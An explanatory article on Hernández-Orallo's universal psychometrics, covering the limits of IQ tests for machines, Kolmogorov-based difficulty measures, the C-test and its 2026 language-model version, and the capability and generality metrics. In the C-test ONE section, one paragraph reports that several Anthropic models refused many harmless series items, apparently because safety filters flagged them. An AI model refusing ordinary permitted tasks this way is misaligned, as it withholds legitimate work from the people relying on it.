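# Hernández-Orallo's universal psychometrics and the measurement of generality in humans, animals and machines

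## What is universal psychometrics, and why were human tests not enough?

Universal psychometrics is the study of how to measure the cognitive abilities of any system that behaves, whether a person, an animal, a computer program or some mixture of these. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked towards it since the 1990s, much of that time with David Dowe of Monash University. Hernández-Orallo is Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, a professor in Valencia and a member of the scientific panel of the European Union's AI Office.

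Suppose someone wants to compare how well a person, a crow and a program reason. A specialist in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits with tests, would give the person a booklet of questions and report how the result ranks among other people's. A comparative psychologist cannot explain a task to a crow, so they would build an apparatus and reward success with food. An AI researcher would run the program on a benchmark (a fixed collection of problems) and report the share it solved. Each procedure suits its own subjects, but the results have no common unit, so nobody can say whether an IQ of 110 is more or less than a crow's success on the fourth attempt or a program's 87% on a benchmark.

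### How psychometrics measures people

Psychometrics rests on the observation that, across a group of people, scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Psychometricians call this the positive manifold. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one subject or test tended to do well in others, even those with little in common with it. He proposed that a single common factor, g, contributes to every score. In the simplest version, a person's standardised score on a test is $\lambda g$ plus a remainder specific to that test, where $\lambda$ is the test's "g loading", its correlation with the factor. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If matrix puzzles, vocabulary and arithmetic have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, puzzles should correlate 0.56 with vocabulary and 0.48 with arithmetic, and vocabulary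 0.42 with arithmetic. In practice, psychometricians start with the observed correlations and look for the loadings that come closest to reproducing them.

So the g factor summarises how scores vary across a group. One person's scores alone give no correlations, so a psychometrician can estimate where that person stands on g only by using loadings that came from other people. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015) call what lies beneath g a matter of "high controversy" in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* The well-known Cattell-Horn-Carroll model puts g at the top, ten broad abilities such as short-term memory and visual processing under it, and many narrow abilities under those.

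A test-maker also needs to know how hard the items are. The crude measure is the percentage of a sample who solve each one. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, improves on this by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. A common version gives the probability that someone of ability $\theta$ solves an item of difficulty $b$ as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

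where $a$ governs how sharply the probability rises with ability. At $\theta = b$ the chance of success is one half. Nobody observes $\theta$ or $b$ directly. Software takes the whole table of right and wrong answers and searches for the values that make that table most probable. An item that only the strongest test-takers solve gets a high $b$, and the strongest test-takers are the ones who solve items with a high $b$. This is circular, but harmlessly so, because the fit settles both at once. It does leave the scale floating: add 5 to every $\theta$ and every $b$ and no prediction changes. Psychometricians usually pin it down by setting the group's mean ability to zero, much as they set the mean adult IQ to 100 and its standard deviation to 15.

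The resulting numbers are population-relative: a test-taker's value depends on who else took the test. This causes limited problems among people, because if the same curves hold in two groups, the difficulties from one will match those from the other, apart from a shift and a stretch of the scale. It becomes a serious problem when a test-taker finds the hard items easy and the easy ones hard.

### What a machine's IQ score would mean

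In 2011, after IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, issued a challenge in which the journal's board and other intelligence researchers would assemble a battery of IQ tests for computers. Programmers could see the types of test in advance at the lower level of the challenge but not at the upper level, and only a computer that passed the upper level would count as truly intelligent. Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

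Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that someone already had. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe had published a Perl program of about 960 lines, which took a quarter of a semester's work on an undergraduate project. For number series, it checked a short list of patterns: arithmetic and geometric progressions, squares, cubes, Fibonacci sequences and a few hybrids. For items that ask for a prefix or suffix, it used a list of 25,143 words. For every other format, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for random guessing.

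Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, reproduces the program's results on twelve tests. The program scored above 100 on seven of eight tests by Eysenck, with a best of 112.5, and 59 and 60 on two other tests. Its mean was 96.27, a little below the human average. The scores presumably varied with how many items in each test were in formats that the program covered. Sanghi and Dowe insisted that their program was not intelligent.

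Why, then, does the same score mean something when a person gets it? The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. People who complete number series well tend to do well on many other mental tests.
2. This test-taker completes number series well.
3. So this test-taker probably does well on many other mental tests.

Psychometricians established premise 1 by testing people, so it supports the conclusion when the test-taker is another person. It doesn't support the conclusion about a Perl program, which in this case is plainly false.

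Keeping only items with high g loadings would not reliably fix the tests, because a loading is a correlation within a population and there is no reason for it to carry over to a very different one. This selection assumes that the low-loading items are the ones specialised programs can solve. Arithmetic fits that assumption, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out two tasks that don't. Simple programs can solve series completion, which has a very high loading in humans, while websites at the time used distorted letters to keep programs out, although reading them presumably has a very low loading.

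Researchers also can't simply re-norm the tests on machines, because there is no reference population of machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the notion of an average machine "ridiculous". A programmer can write a machine that fails every easy item and solves every hard one, and item response theory (IRT) handles that kind of test-taker worst. If researchers keep the human norms instead, nobody can interpret the scores. Besold and colleagues ask what an IQ of 20, or of 524, would mean for a machine.

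Tests can also miss intelligence that is there. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose very slow and limited means of output would have severely handicapped him in a conventional test. Hawking's examiners would at least have known about this handicap, but examiners of an unfamiliar machine might not know whether a low score came from poor reasoning or from the language of the instructions.

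The Perl program passed some tests that its authors had not seen, but only in formats they knew, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concede to Detterman that experts could put together a battery to defeat it. They object that the experts would choose items that people pass and current programs fail, programmers would catch up, and the experts would have to choose again. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, work this way. In their view, such a battery would measure distance from the current state of AI more than intelligence. This seems right about a battery that its makers keep revising to stay ahead of machines. The objection has less force against a broad battery that they fix beforehand and keep secret, and the argument against that kind has to rest mostly on the lack of a reference population.

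*Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, a survey by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, supported the worry about narrow programs. It reviewed about thirty systems, from a geometric-analogy solver of the 1960s to Spaun, a model brain of 2.5 million simulated neurons. Half of the papers had appeared since 2011. Very few of the systems attempted more than one kind of test. One exception, a learning system named gErl, could do matrix puzzles, odd-one-out problems and letter series. Many systems also had part of the solution coded by hand. Adding more kinds of test would not solve the problem if programmers respond with a "big switch", a small program that recognises the type of problem and passes it to a specialised routine. The survey therefore recommends replacing fixed collections with generators that keep producing new items over many kinds of problem.

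General-purpose language models have since weakened this part of the case, because a single model will attempt all of these formats, but they do not supply the missing norms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo objected to human tests and human norms, but they expected most psychometric techniques to carry over.

### Tasks and abilities

The quarrel over IQ reflects a more general distinction between measuring performance on a task and measuring an ability. Hernández-Orallo traces this distinction to two definitions of AI. John McCarthy defined the field as making intelligent machines, while Marvin Minsky defined it as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. AI evaluation mostly followed Minsky, and by that standard the record was already impressive in 2014. Machines had overtaken people at calculation in the nineteenth century, at cryptography in the 1940s and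 at chess in the 1990s. But no single system could do all of these things, or learn to. IBM's engineers had also built so much of the solution into Deep Blue that the chess victory was arguably as much theirs as the machine's.

Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property of an individual that allows it to perform well in a *range* of information-processing tasks. A task is an instrument that an examiner can administer, whereas an ability is a construct that the examiner has to infer. An ability may be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. Whether to measure task performance or abilities depends on the system. If a program only translates technical manuals, its performance on that task is what matters. But owners of a household robot or a digital assistant will think of uses that its designers didn't foresee, so a list of its past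 successes is a poor guide. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, adopts the distinction between tasks and abilities and warns that isolated successes on tasks reveal little about how a system copes with variation and change.

The arithmetic is the same in both cases. If $M$ is a set of tasks, $p(\mu)$ the weight of task $\mu$ and $R(\pi,\mu)$ the result of system $\pi$ on it, the average performance is

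$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\, \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value, in case results vary from one attempt to the next. Everything turns on $M$ and $p$. Take a program that solves all the easy items and none of the hard ones. It scores 0.9 on a test that is nine-tenths easy and 0.1 on a test that is nine-tenths hard, without any change in the program. Anyone who wants to read an ability off such a score needs a reason for the choice of tasks and weights, and a way of telling easy from hard that does not depend on who else sat the test.

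### The machine kingdom

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda (2014), in *Universal psychometrics*, made this into a research programme. It covers the "machine kingdom", which Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Extended Nature*, defines as "the set of all computable interactive systems". This set includes every program and robot that anyone could build, hybrids, collectives such as a team of people and bots, and, as a special case, living organisms.

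The rest of the vocabulary follows from that choice. Hernández-Orallo describes a subject as an interactive system with bounded computing resources, and a cognitive task as another interactive system that also produces a score. An interface connects them, and the examiner may adapt it (with larger print, food pellets or a data feed, for example) as long as the items stay equally hard. An ability corresponds to a class of tasks, and merging two classes gives a broader ability. Tasks and abilities therefore lie on one continuum, from a single specific task to general intelligence, which covers all cognitive tasks. An item's difficulty is computed from the item itself. If this works, measurements no longer depend on a population, except for social abilities, where the other participants are part of the task.

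An early popular article on the programme, The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?*, argues from the Church-Turing thesis that a test that works for every machine must also work for every animal. The thesis holds that a universal computer can carry out any effective computation. The argument needs a stronger premise, that whatever an animal's brain does is computable, which most cognitive scientists would probably accept. Someone who rejects it could still use the tests on animals, but the argument would no longer guarantee that they work.

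Universal psychometrics is distinct from the search for a single test that fits everyone, although Hernández-Orallo and Dowe did propose such a "universal test" in 2010. It would use rewards in place of instructions, start with very simple environments, and adjust to the subject's level and speed. The examiner could stop it at any time, but the estimate would improve the longer it ran. Preliminary trials gave people and Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from reward, the same exercises through different interfaces. The results were consistent within each kind of subject but made less sense together, because they failed to show the real gap between a person and Q-learning. Hernández-Orallo attributes this to the limits of the set-up, which had no social behaviour, no noise and only simple patterns, and did not yet adapt to the subject. The Conversation's article presents the outcome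 as partly encouraging, since it shows that such tests are falsifiable.

Universal psychometrics does not depend on that test. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles*, defines it as evaluating the cognitive abilities of any kind of subject "with or without universal tests". Allowing other tests is useful in practice because the less an examiner knows about a subject, the longer and less precise the measurement becomes. IQ tests work as well as they do on people because their makers could assume so much about people, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo did not want to replace them for testing humans.

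### *The Measure of All Minds*

Hernández-Orallo (2017) gathered two decades of this work into *The Measure of All Minds*, a five-part book from Cambridge University Press. Part I introduces the machine kingdom and the problem of scales that span it. Part II surveys how psychologists test people, how biologists test animals and how engineers test AI, and explains why the three approaches do not fit together. Part III, the theoretical core, builds tasks, difficulty, tests and abilities from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how short a program can produce a given object. It then arrives at general intelligence, which a 2021 paper later split into capability and generality. Part IV extends the approach to development, social skills, language and collectives. Part V returns to universal tests, then covers personhood, superintelligence and risk.

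The book's main questions include whether IQ tests are valid for arbitrary machines, whether one can define difficulty without a population, whether a universal g factor is possible, and whether computational principles alone can define intelligence. In the *Preface*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) presents the project as rethinking the classical tools of psychometrics and comparative psychology rather than discarding them.

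Hernández-Orallo's book won the Association of American Publishers' 2018 PROSE Award for computing and information science. The publisher's page includes praise for the book, some of it from his co-authors Dowe and Ute Schmid. Detterman's endorsement is more interesting, given the history. He calls the book "a vital achievement and necessary first step" towards uniting research on human and artificial intelligence. Stephen Cave, in the *Financial Times*, welcomed a less human-centred understanding of intelligence, and Robert Greene, in *PsycCRITIQUES*, admired the range of scholarship.

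The blog Bayesian Investor gave the book a more mixed review, also titled *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). The reviewer thought the best parts approached the quality of Judea Pearl's *Causality*, but found the book poorly focused and further from achieving its author's ambitions than Pearl's was. Much of it is survey, and the reviewer read nearly 200 pages before feeling sure that it would address anything important. The C-test, a series-completion test in which a mathematical formula fixes both the right answers and the difficulty, changed the reviewer's mind. The reviewer's excitement faded because the book goes on to explain that the Perl program does about as well as people on this kind of test too.

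Hernández-Orallo holds that the ability to compress data is close to intelligence but is not an adequate measure of it, because some algorithms beat people at lossless compression without being more intelligent. The reviewer also objected that this comparison is unfair, since people are much better at lossy compression, which keeps the gist and drops the detail. This is a reasonable objection to the counterexample, but it does not show that compression would be an adequate measure, and the reviewer knew of no good way to measure human compression to settle the matter.

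## How can difficulty be measured without a reference group?

Hernández-Orallo (2013) points out in *Complexity distribution of agent policies* that psychometricians generally derive an item's difficulty from the results of earlier test-takers rather than from a theory of what makes the item hard. Difficulty measured this way is extrinsic to the item, and it makes every score relative to the population of earlier test-takers.

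Extrinsic difficulty also cannot distinguish between items at the top of the scale. If every person and every program fails two items, both have a success rate of zero, even if one is barely out of reach and the other is far beyond them all.

Universal psychometrics therefore needs an intrinsic *difficulty function*, a rule that computes an item's difficulty from the item itself. Psychologists have long tried to measure difficulty by counting the elements a solver must keep in mind at once. Hernández-Orallo objects that such counts suit only people, since many tasks that are very hard for people are easy for machines and vice versa. The alternative starts from the length of computer programs.

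### Program length and search time

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K_U(x) = \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and $U$ is the reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list of results can print them.

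Nobody can compute $K$ in general. A search may find shorter and shorter programs, but it cannot prove that it has found the shortest. $K$ also depends on the machine $U$. Switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other, but that constant can be large compared with the complexity of a short test item.

The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a variant that also counts running time. If program $p$ takes $\tau(p)$ steps, then

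$$Kt(x) = \min_p\{\ell(p) + \log_2 \tau(p)\}$$

over all programs that output $x$. Suppose the best program is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps. As $\log_2 1024 = 10$, $Kt$ is 30. A 25-bit program that needed only 32 steps would give the same value.

This sum measures how long a blind search would take. Levin's universal search runs all programs in rounds, and in round $k$ it runs each program of length $\ell$ for up to $2^{k-\ell}$ steps. The 20-bit program gets one step in round 20, two in round 21, and the 1,024 steps it needs in round 30. By then the search has used roughly $2^{30}$ steps, about a billion. Each extra bit of $Kt$ doubles the search time, whether it comes from a longer program or a slower one. No general method is faster by more than a constant factor, although that factor can be enormous.

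$Kt$ is computable, unlike $K$, because a program that stores $x$ and prints it gives an upper bound on $Kt$. The search can abandon any other program once its length plus the logarithm of its running time exceeds that bound.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) extends the idea to tasks in general and defines difficulty as the logarithm of the computational steps needed to find an acceptable solution and verify it. A task therefore has no definite difficulty until someone decides how good a result must be to count as acceptable. The definition also separates finding a solution from running it. Working out from a few examples how to sort a list may take a long search, even if the resulting procedure sorts any list quickly.

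### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used $Kt$ in the C-test, which they published in 1998 and Hernández-Orallo developed further in 2000. A simple artificial computer generates series of letters that the test-taker must continue. The difficulty of a series is the $Kt$ of the simplest program found for it.

Any finite series has many possible continuations, so the C-test also requires each item to be *unquestionable*, meaning that no other program of similar length fits the letters shown but predicts a different continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because "the $n$th letter $n$ times" predicts another c, while "one a, then every letter twice" predicts d, and the two rules are about equally short. The requirement also excludes random strings, which have the highest complexity but no pattern to find. The shortest program for such a string just lists its letters,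 and a program that lists the same letters with a different ending is about the same length.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives the scoring rule:

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h^e \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Hit}(\pi, x_{i,h})$$

The inner sum is the share of the $N$ series at difficulty $h$ that subject $\pi$ continues correctly. The exponent $e$ sets how much more the hard levels count. With $e = 0$, all levels count equally, and a subject that solves every series up to level 5 and none beyond it scores 5. The 2021 definition of capability builds on a similar sum.

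In preliminary trials, people's success fell as $h$ rose and was very low from level 8 on. Their scores also correlated with their IQ results. These results are good evidence for the difficulty function, because it contains no information about people. They don't make the C-test a fair comparison between people and machines, given how well the Perl program does on such series.

### From series to environments

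In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter applied similar mathematics to agents that act. An agent sends actions to an environment, receives observations and rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Its *universal intelligence* is its expected performance over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighing more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. According to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), the measure puts simple agents in the natural order and extends all the way up to AIXI, a theoretical superintelligent agent. A practical test would try the agent on a large sample of simulated environments.

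Hernández-Orallo denies that this is the proper generalisation of the C-test. An environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits, whereas most examiners would want hard problems to count at least as much as easy ones. Another problem is that $K(\mu)$ measures the complexity of the environment rather than that of the solution. The two are the same in a letter series, because the program that generates the series is also the answer. But a very complicated environment may be easy because there is a simple way to do well in it.

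The choice of reference machine also matters more here. A constant shift in $K$ makes little difference when $K$ is large, but the formula puts most of its weight on the few environments where $K$ is smallest, and changing the machine can reorder them. An examiner can get virtually any performance measure by choosing the machine. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter found that calling an agent "optimal" means very little if the machine is badly chosen.

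In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a universal test to make Legg and Hutter's definition usable. They required environments to react immediately, to discriminate between agents and to be balanced, so that no agent gains just from how rewards are distributed. They also gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had. Because this "anytime" test adapts to the examinee, the examiner does not have to set a balance between simple and complex environments in advance.

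Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, ran the trial that compared people with Q-learning, using a simplified version of the test without the adaptive part. Twenty students and staff from a university department took it. The subject moved between coloured cells alongside two figures called Good and Evil. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. Both repeated the same fixed pattern of moves, and the subject had to work out which was which and where they would go next. The seven exercises grew from 3 cells and 20 steps to 9 cells and 80 steps, and the team planned for them to take about 20 minutes in total. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and a subject moving at random would score 0 on average.

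People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.506), so the test did not distinguish them. The complexity measure, which was the compressed length of Good and Evil's pattern, predicted rewards to some extent, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. An intrinsic measure of difficulty therefore worked for both kinds of subject.

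Insa-Cabrera and colleagues' main conclusion was that the test was not general enough. They did not conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university lecturer. They had tuned its two parameters by trying 400 combinations on environments of this kind, and they could reset the program between exercises but not the people.

Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis that Hernández-Orallo supervised, states the standard behind this verdict, which is that differences in score should match the real difference in intelligence that one expects. The check is sensible, but it means the experimenters judge whether the test has worked by how intelligent they already think people and Q-learning are. This is in tension with the programme's aim of doing without such reference points.

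### C-test ONE

In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, returned to series with a new reference machine, a language model. The program is now a prompt in ordinary English. Its cost is the number of bits in

$$c_M(p \mid x) = -\log_2 P_M(p \mid x)$$

where $P_M(p \mid x)$ is the probability that model $M$ gives to the text $p$ after reading the terms $x$. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits, so familiar wording is cheap and odd wording is expensive. If $y$ is the correct continuation, the difficulty of the item is

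$$Kt_M(y \mid x) = \min_p\{c_M(p \mid x) + \log_2 \tau_M(p, x)\}$$

over all hints $p$ that enable $M$ to produce $y$, with $\tau_M$ the number of tokens (word fragments) that $M$ generates on the way. In words, difficulty is the cost of the cheapest hint that works plus the logarithm of the reasoning it takes. If $M$ needs no hint, only the second term remains.

Replacing the bare computer of the original C-test with a language model allows items to draw on knowledge as well as reasoning. A program on the bare computer would have to spell out the names in "William I, William II, Henry I", but a language model can produce them from just a few common words, such as "the kings and queens of England".

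The pipeline has five stages:

1. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap commercial model, invents a rule on a given theme, with a target number of facts to recall and operations to apply.
2. In a fresh context, Gemini runs the rule repeatedly. The item stays in if the runs agree.
3. Gemini writes shorter versions of the rule, and rival rules that fit the opening terms but then diverge. The reference machine prices them all. If a rival costs no more than the cheapest correct version plus a margin, the pipeline tries a longer opening. The margin is the price of tacking an exception onto a rule, about 21 bits for the main reference machine.
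4. The reference machine sees the opening terms and tries to continue them with various hints. The cheapest hint that works certifies the item and fixes its difficulty.
5. The examinees see only the opening terms and must give the next five. Each model gets three attempts, and all five terms have to be right.

One item alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week: "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and so on for 13 terms. With no hint, the main reference machine, Qwen3-14B (a small open model with 14 billion parameters), got the stars and days right but went back to "sweet" after four tastes, because the opening shows only four. The hint "basic tastes" (30.8 bits) didn't help, but with "5 basic tastes" (31.6 bits) it solved the item after 1,184 tokens. Those tokens add 10.2 bits, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits. Examinees found the missing taste,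 umami, in 14 of 36 attempts, and many made the same mistake as Qwen.

Another item, at 303 bits, pairs the colours of snooker balls with numbers. The fourth term is "brown 71". A brown ball is worth 4, and $4 \times 4 = 16$, whose square is 256. The digits of 256 add up to 13, adding the position gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71. (An even result would then be halved.) None of the 36 attempts succeeded. Qwen3-14B couldn't find the rule either, but it could apply the rule when given the full statement, which is how a weak examiner can certify questions for much stronger examinees.

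Gemini generated 151 items. Of these, 107 passed validation, 71 were unquestionable for Qwen3-14B, and Qwen certified 51. Twelve language models then took the test, and difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with their average success across the 51 items (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67).

| Difficulty (bits) | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
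| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

Hernández-Orallo also fitted a curve of success against difficulty for each model and defined the model's ability as the difficulty at which the curve predicts 50% success. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 143 bits. Ten of the models also appear in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which estimates ability from many models' benchmark results, and the two rankings of those ten correlated at +0.76.

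These results are strong for such a small battery, but they don't show that $Kt$ is the best measure of difficulty. Leaving out the time term changes the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78. Even a simple count of the characters in the rule as Gemini first wrote it gives −0.68, although this count does much worse on the items that other reference machines certified. Hernández-Orallo keeps the time term on theoretical grounds and expects it to matter more in long agentic tasks. The results also don't test whether search doubles with each bit, because a rank correlation shows only that the items are in roughly the right order, not how large the steps between them are.

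Several Anthropic models refused many items, perhaps because their safety filters flagged the series as attempted tricks. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass refused requests to another model, which answered about two fifths of the items for Claude Fable 5.1. He counted any remaining refusals as failures, but treating them as missing data leaves the main correlation at −0.79.

### How much depends on the reference machine?

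Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, $Kt$ is computable, but the values in C-test ONE are still only upper bounds because the pipeline tries a limited number of hints. One item begins "yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5", which are the month names reversed, cut to three letters and numbered. The winning hint was "Month names reversed". The pipeline had also scored "Months reversed", which took 1.5 fewer bits, but never ran it.

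Hernández-Orallo accepts that difficulty depends on the machine used to measure it, and argues for choosing a good one. Every measure of this kind needs some machine, and a language model at least has the language and knowledge that people and current AI systems share. In a sense this brings back a reference group, the people whose writing trained the model. But they are not test-takers, and adding or removing a test-taker doesn't change any of the difficulties.

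To see how much the choice of machine matters, Hernández-Orallo repeated the procedure with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model of the same family, and with Phi-4-reasoning, a model of similar size to Qwen3-14B from a different developer. The procedure certified 32 items with Qwen3-8B and 38 with Phi-4-reasoning, and difficulty correlated with success at −0.53 and −0.72 respectively. The twelve examinees ranked in nearly the same order under all three machines, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Ability levels under one machine were also nearly proportional to those under another. For example, levels under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B.

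The difficulty of single items is less stable across machines. The series of months has a difficulty of 50 bits under Qwen3-14B, 114 under Qwen3-8B and 128 under Phi-4-reasoning, because only Qwen3-14B could solve it with a three-word hint. Difficulty under each of the two larger machines also predicted that machine's own failures somewhat better than the other's, so Hernández-Orallo left all three machines out of the main ranking. The objection therefore does little to undermine the order of the models, but it casts considerable doubt on the number of bits assigned to any one item.

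It is strongest at the top of the scale. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, the fitted success rate falls below one third at about 190 bits, while certified items reach 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls this range the model's "supra-intelligence window", meaning room for measuring stronger systems. It contains only ten items, and only one is above 303 bits. Sol solved two of the ten on most attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Only Qwen3-14B certified these ten items, so no other machine confirms their difficulty. Two are probably overrated, because Qwen needed lists such as the rainbow colours spelled out, and the strongest models solved both on most attempts. The other eight do look hard for everyone.

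A low $Kt$ can mislead too. A rule that takes one line to state, such as "the first byte of a standard hash", can produce terms that reveal nothing about it. Such an item would be rated easy, but nobody could solve it. C-test ONE avoids this only because its reference machines cannot compute hashes. The check for rival rules also missed simpler readings of three of the 51 items, including one that uses the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers but shows only terms below 10. Without those three items, the correlation strengthens to −0.84.

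C-test ONE contains only series, in English and mostly about Western culture. Other reference machines could supply other languages and cultures. To go beyond series, Hernández-Orallo suggests using small games and measuring their difficulty by the complexity of a good strategy, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure uses the complexity of the game's description.

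## How are capability and generality separated, and what did the measurements show?

Once every item has a difficulty, an examiner can plot an agent's success rate against it. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) calls this plot an *agent characteristic curve* and summarises it with two numbers. *Capability* measures how far up the difficulty scale the agent succeeds, and *generality* measures how close it comes to succeeding at all the tasks below that point.

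Variation in an agent's scores from test to test can be a misleading measure of its generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of two agents that each average 62.5% on six tests of four items. The first scores something on every test and the second scores zero on two of them, so the first looks more general by this measure. But the second reliably solves the easy items and fails the hard ones, whereas the first fails every item of one type, however easy.

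### From a curve to two numbers

Let $\psi(h)$ be the agent's success rate on items of difficulty $h$. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

This measure of capability extends the C-test's score, with all difficulty levels weighted equally, to a continuous scale. It has the same units as difficulty and, unlike an average score, does not rise when a test contains extra easy items.

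Generality needs one more quantity, which gives harder successes more weight:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

$M/\Psi$ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. If the agent solves everything up to $\Psi$ and nothing beyond, its successes lie evenly between 0 and $\Psi$, so their average difficulty is $\Psi/2$ and $2M = \Psi^2$. Any other curve with the same area has some of its successes further up the scale, which makes $M$ larger. The excess gives the *spread*:

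$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}$$

Generality is $1/S$, which is infinite for a perfect step.

Because $1/S$ depends on the units of difficulty, comparing different tests requires a normalised version. On a scale from 0 to $q$, $S^2$ equals $\Psi(q-\Psi)$ for an agent with the same success rate at every level, and twice that for an agent that solves only the hardest items. Normalised generality is therefore

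$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{S^2}{\Psi(q-\Psi)}$$

and runs from −1 to +1. It is above zero exactly when the agent's successes are, on average, easier than the midpoint of the scale.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' printed equation puts a square root over the corresponding fraction. This must be a mistake, because it would require taking the root of a negative number for any agent that does better on easy items. Their results fit the version without the root. For the twelve programs in the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship, on a scale from 0 to 12, that version gives the published mean of 0.73, whereas taking the root and keeping the sign would give 0.84.

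Here are four agents on difficulties from 0 to 10:

| Agent | Capability $\Psi$ | $M$ | Spread $S$ | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 4, nothing beyond | 4 | 8 | 0 | +1 |
| Solves 40% at every level | 4 | 20 | 4.90 | 0 |
| Solves only items above 6 | 4 | 32 | 6.93 | −1 |
| Solves everything up to 2 and half of the rest | 6 | 26 | 4 | +0.33 |

The first three agents have the same capability and would get the same average score on an evenly spaced test. The last agent is more capable than the one that stops at 4, but less general, because it misses half of the items between 2 and 4.

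If an agent is fully general, the difficulty of an item is enough to predict whether the agent will solve it. An agent whose curve drops from 1 to 0 at difficulty 4 solves every item below that difficulty and none above it. A more capable agent that is also fully general will solve everything this one solves. For the agent with 40% success at every level, an item's difficulty doesn't help predict the result.

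### Relation to item response theory and an earlier definition

*I.G.*, an internal report (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), already contains the formula for spread and relates it to IRT. If success falls with difficulty along a cumulative normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\mu$ is well above zero, then capability is $\mu$ and spread is $\sigma$. More generally, for any curve that falls from 1 to 0 without rising, spread is the standard deviation of the difficulties at which it falls.

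Common item response theory (IRT) models assume that success falls as difficulty rises, so someone who fails easy items and solves hard ones counts as a poor fit. Some statistics also flag a perfect step, where someone solves every item up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, as fitting suspiciously well. Capability and spread don't depend on a model, so an examiner can compute them even when the curve is jagged or success rises with difficulty.

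A different definition of generality was around at the same time. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, used the reciprocal of the variation within each difficulty level:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_h \sigma_h^2}$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the agent's results on items of difficulty $h$. Their motivating example was a pocket calculator. It counts as general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers with too many digits, whereas a calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not. The formula handles this case, but it has a hole. The variance is zero at any level where the agent solves everything or nothing, so an agent that solves only the items above 6 also comes out as infinitely general. The 2021 definition gives that agent the lowest possible value.

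### Can an agent gain capability without losing generality?

Under the 2021 definitions, an agent's capability can rise while its spread stays the same. This happens when its curve shifts up the difficulty scale without changing shape, and the agent solves everything in the range this adds at the bottom.

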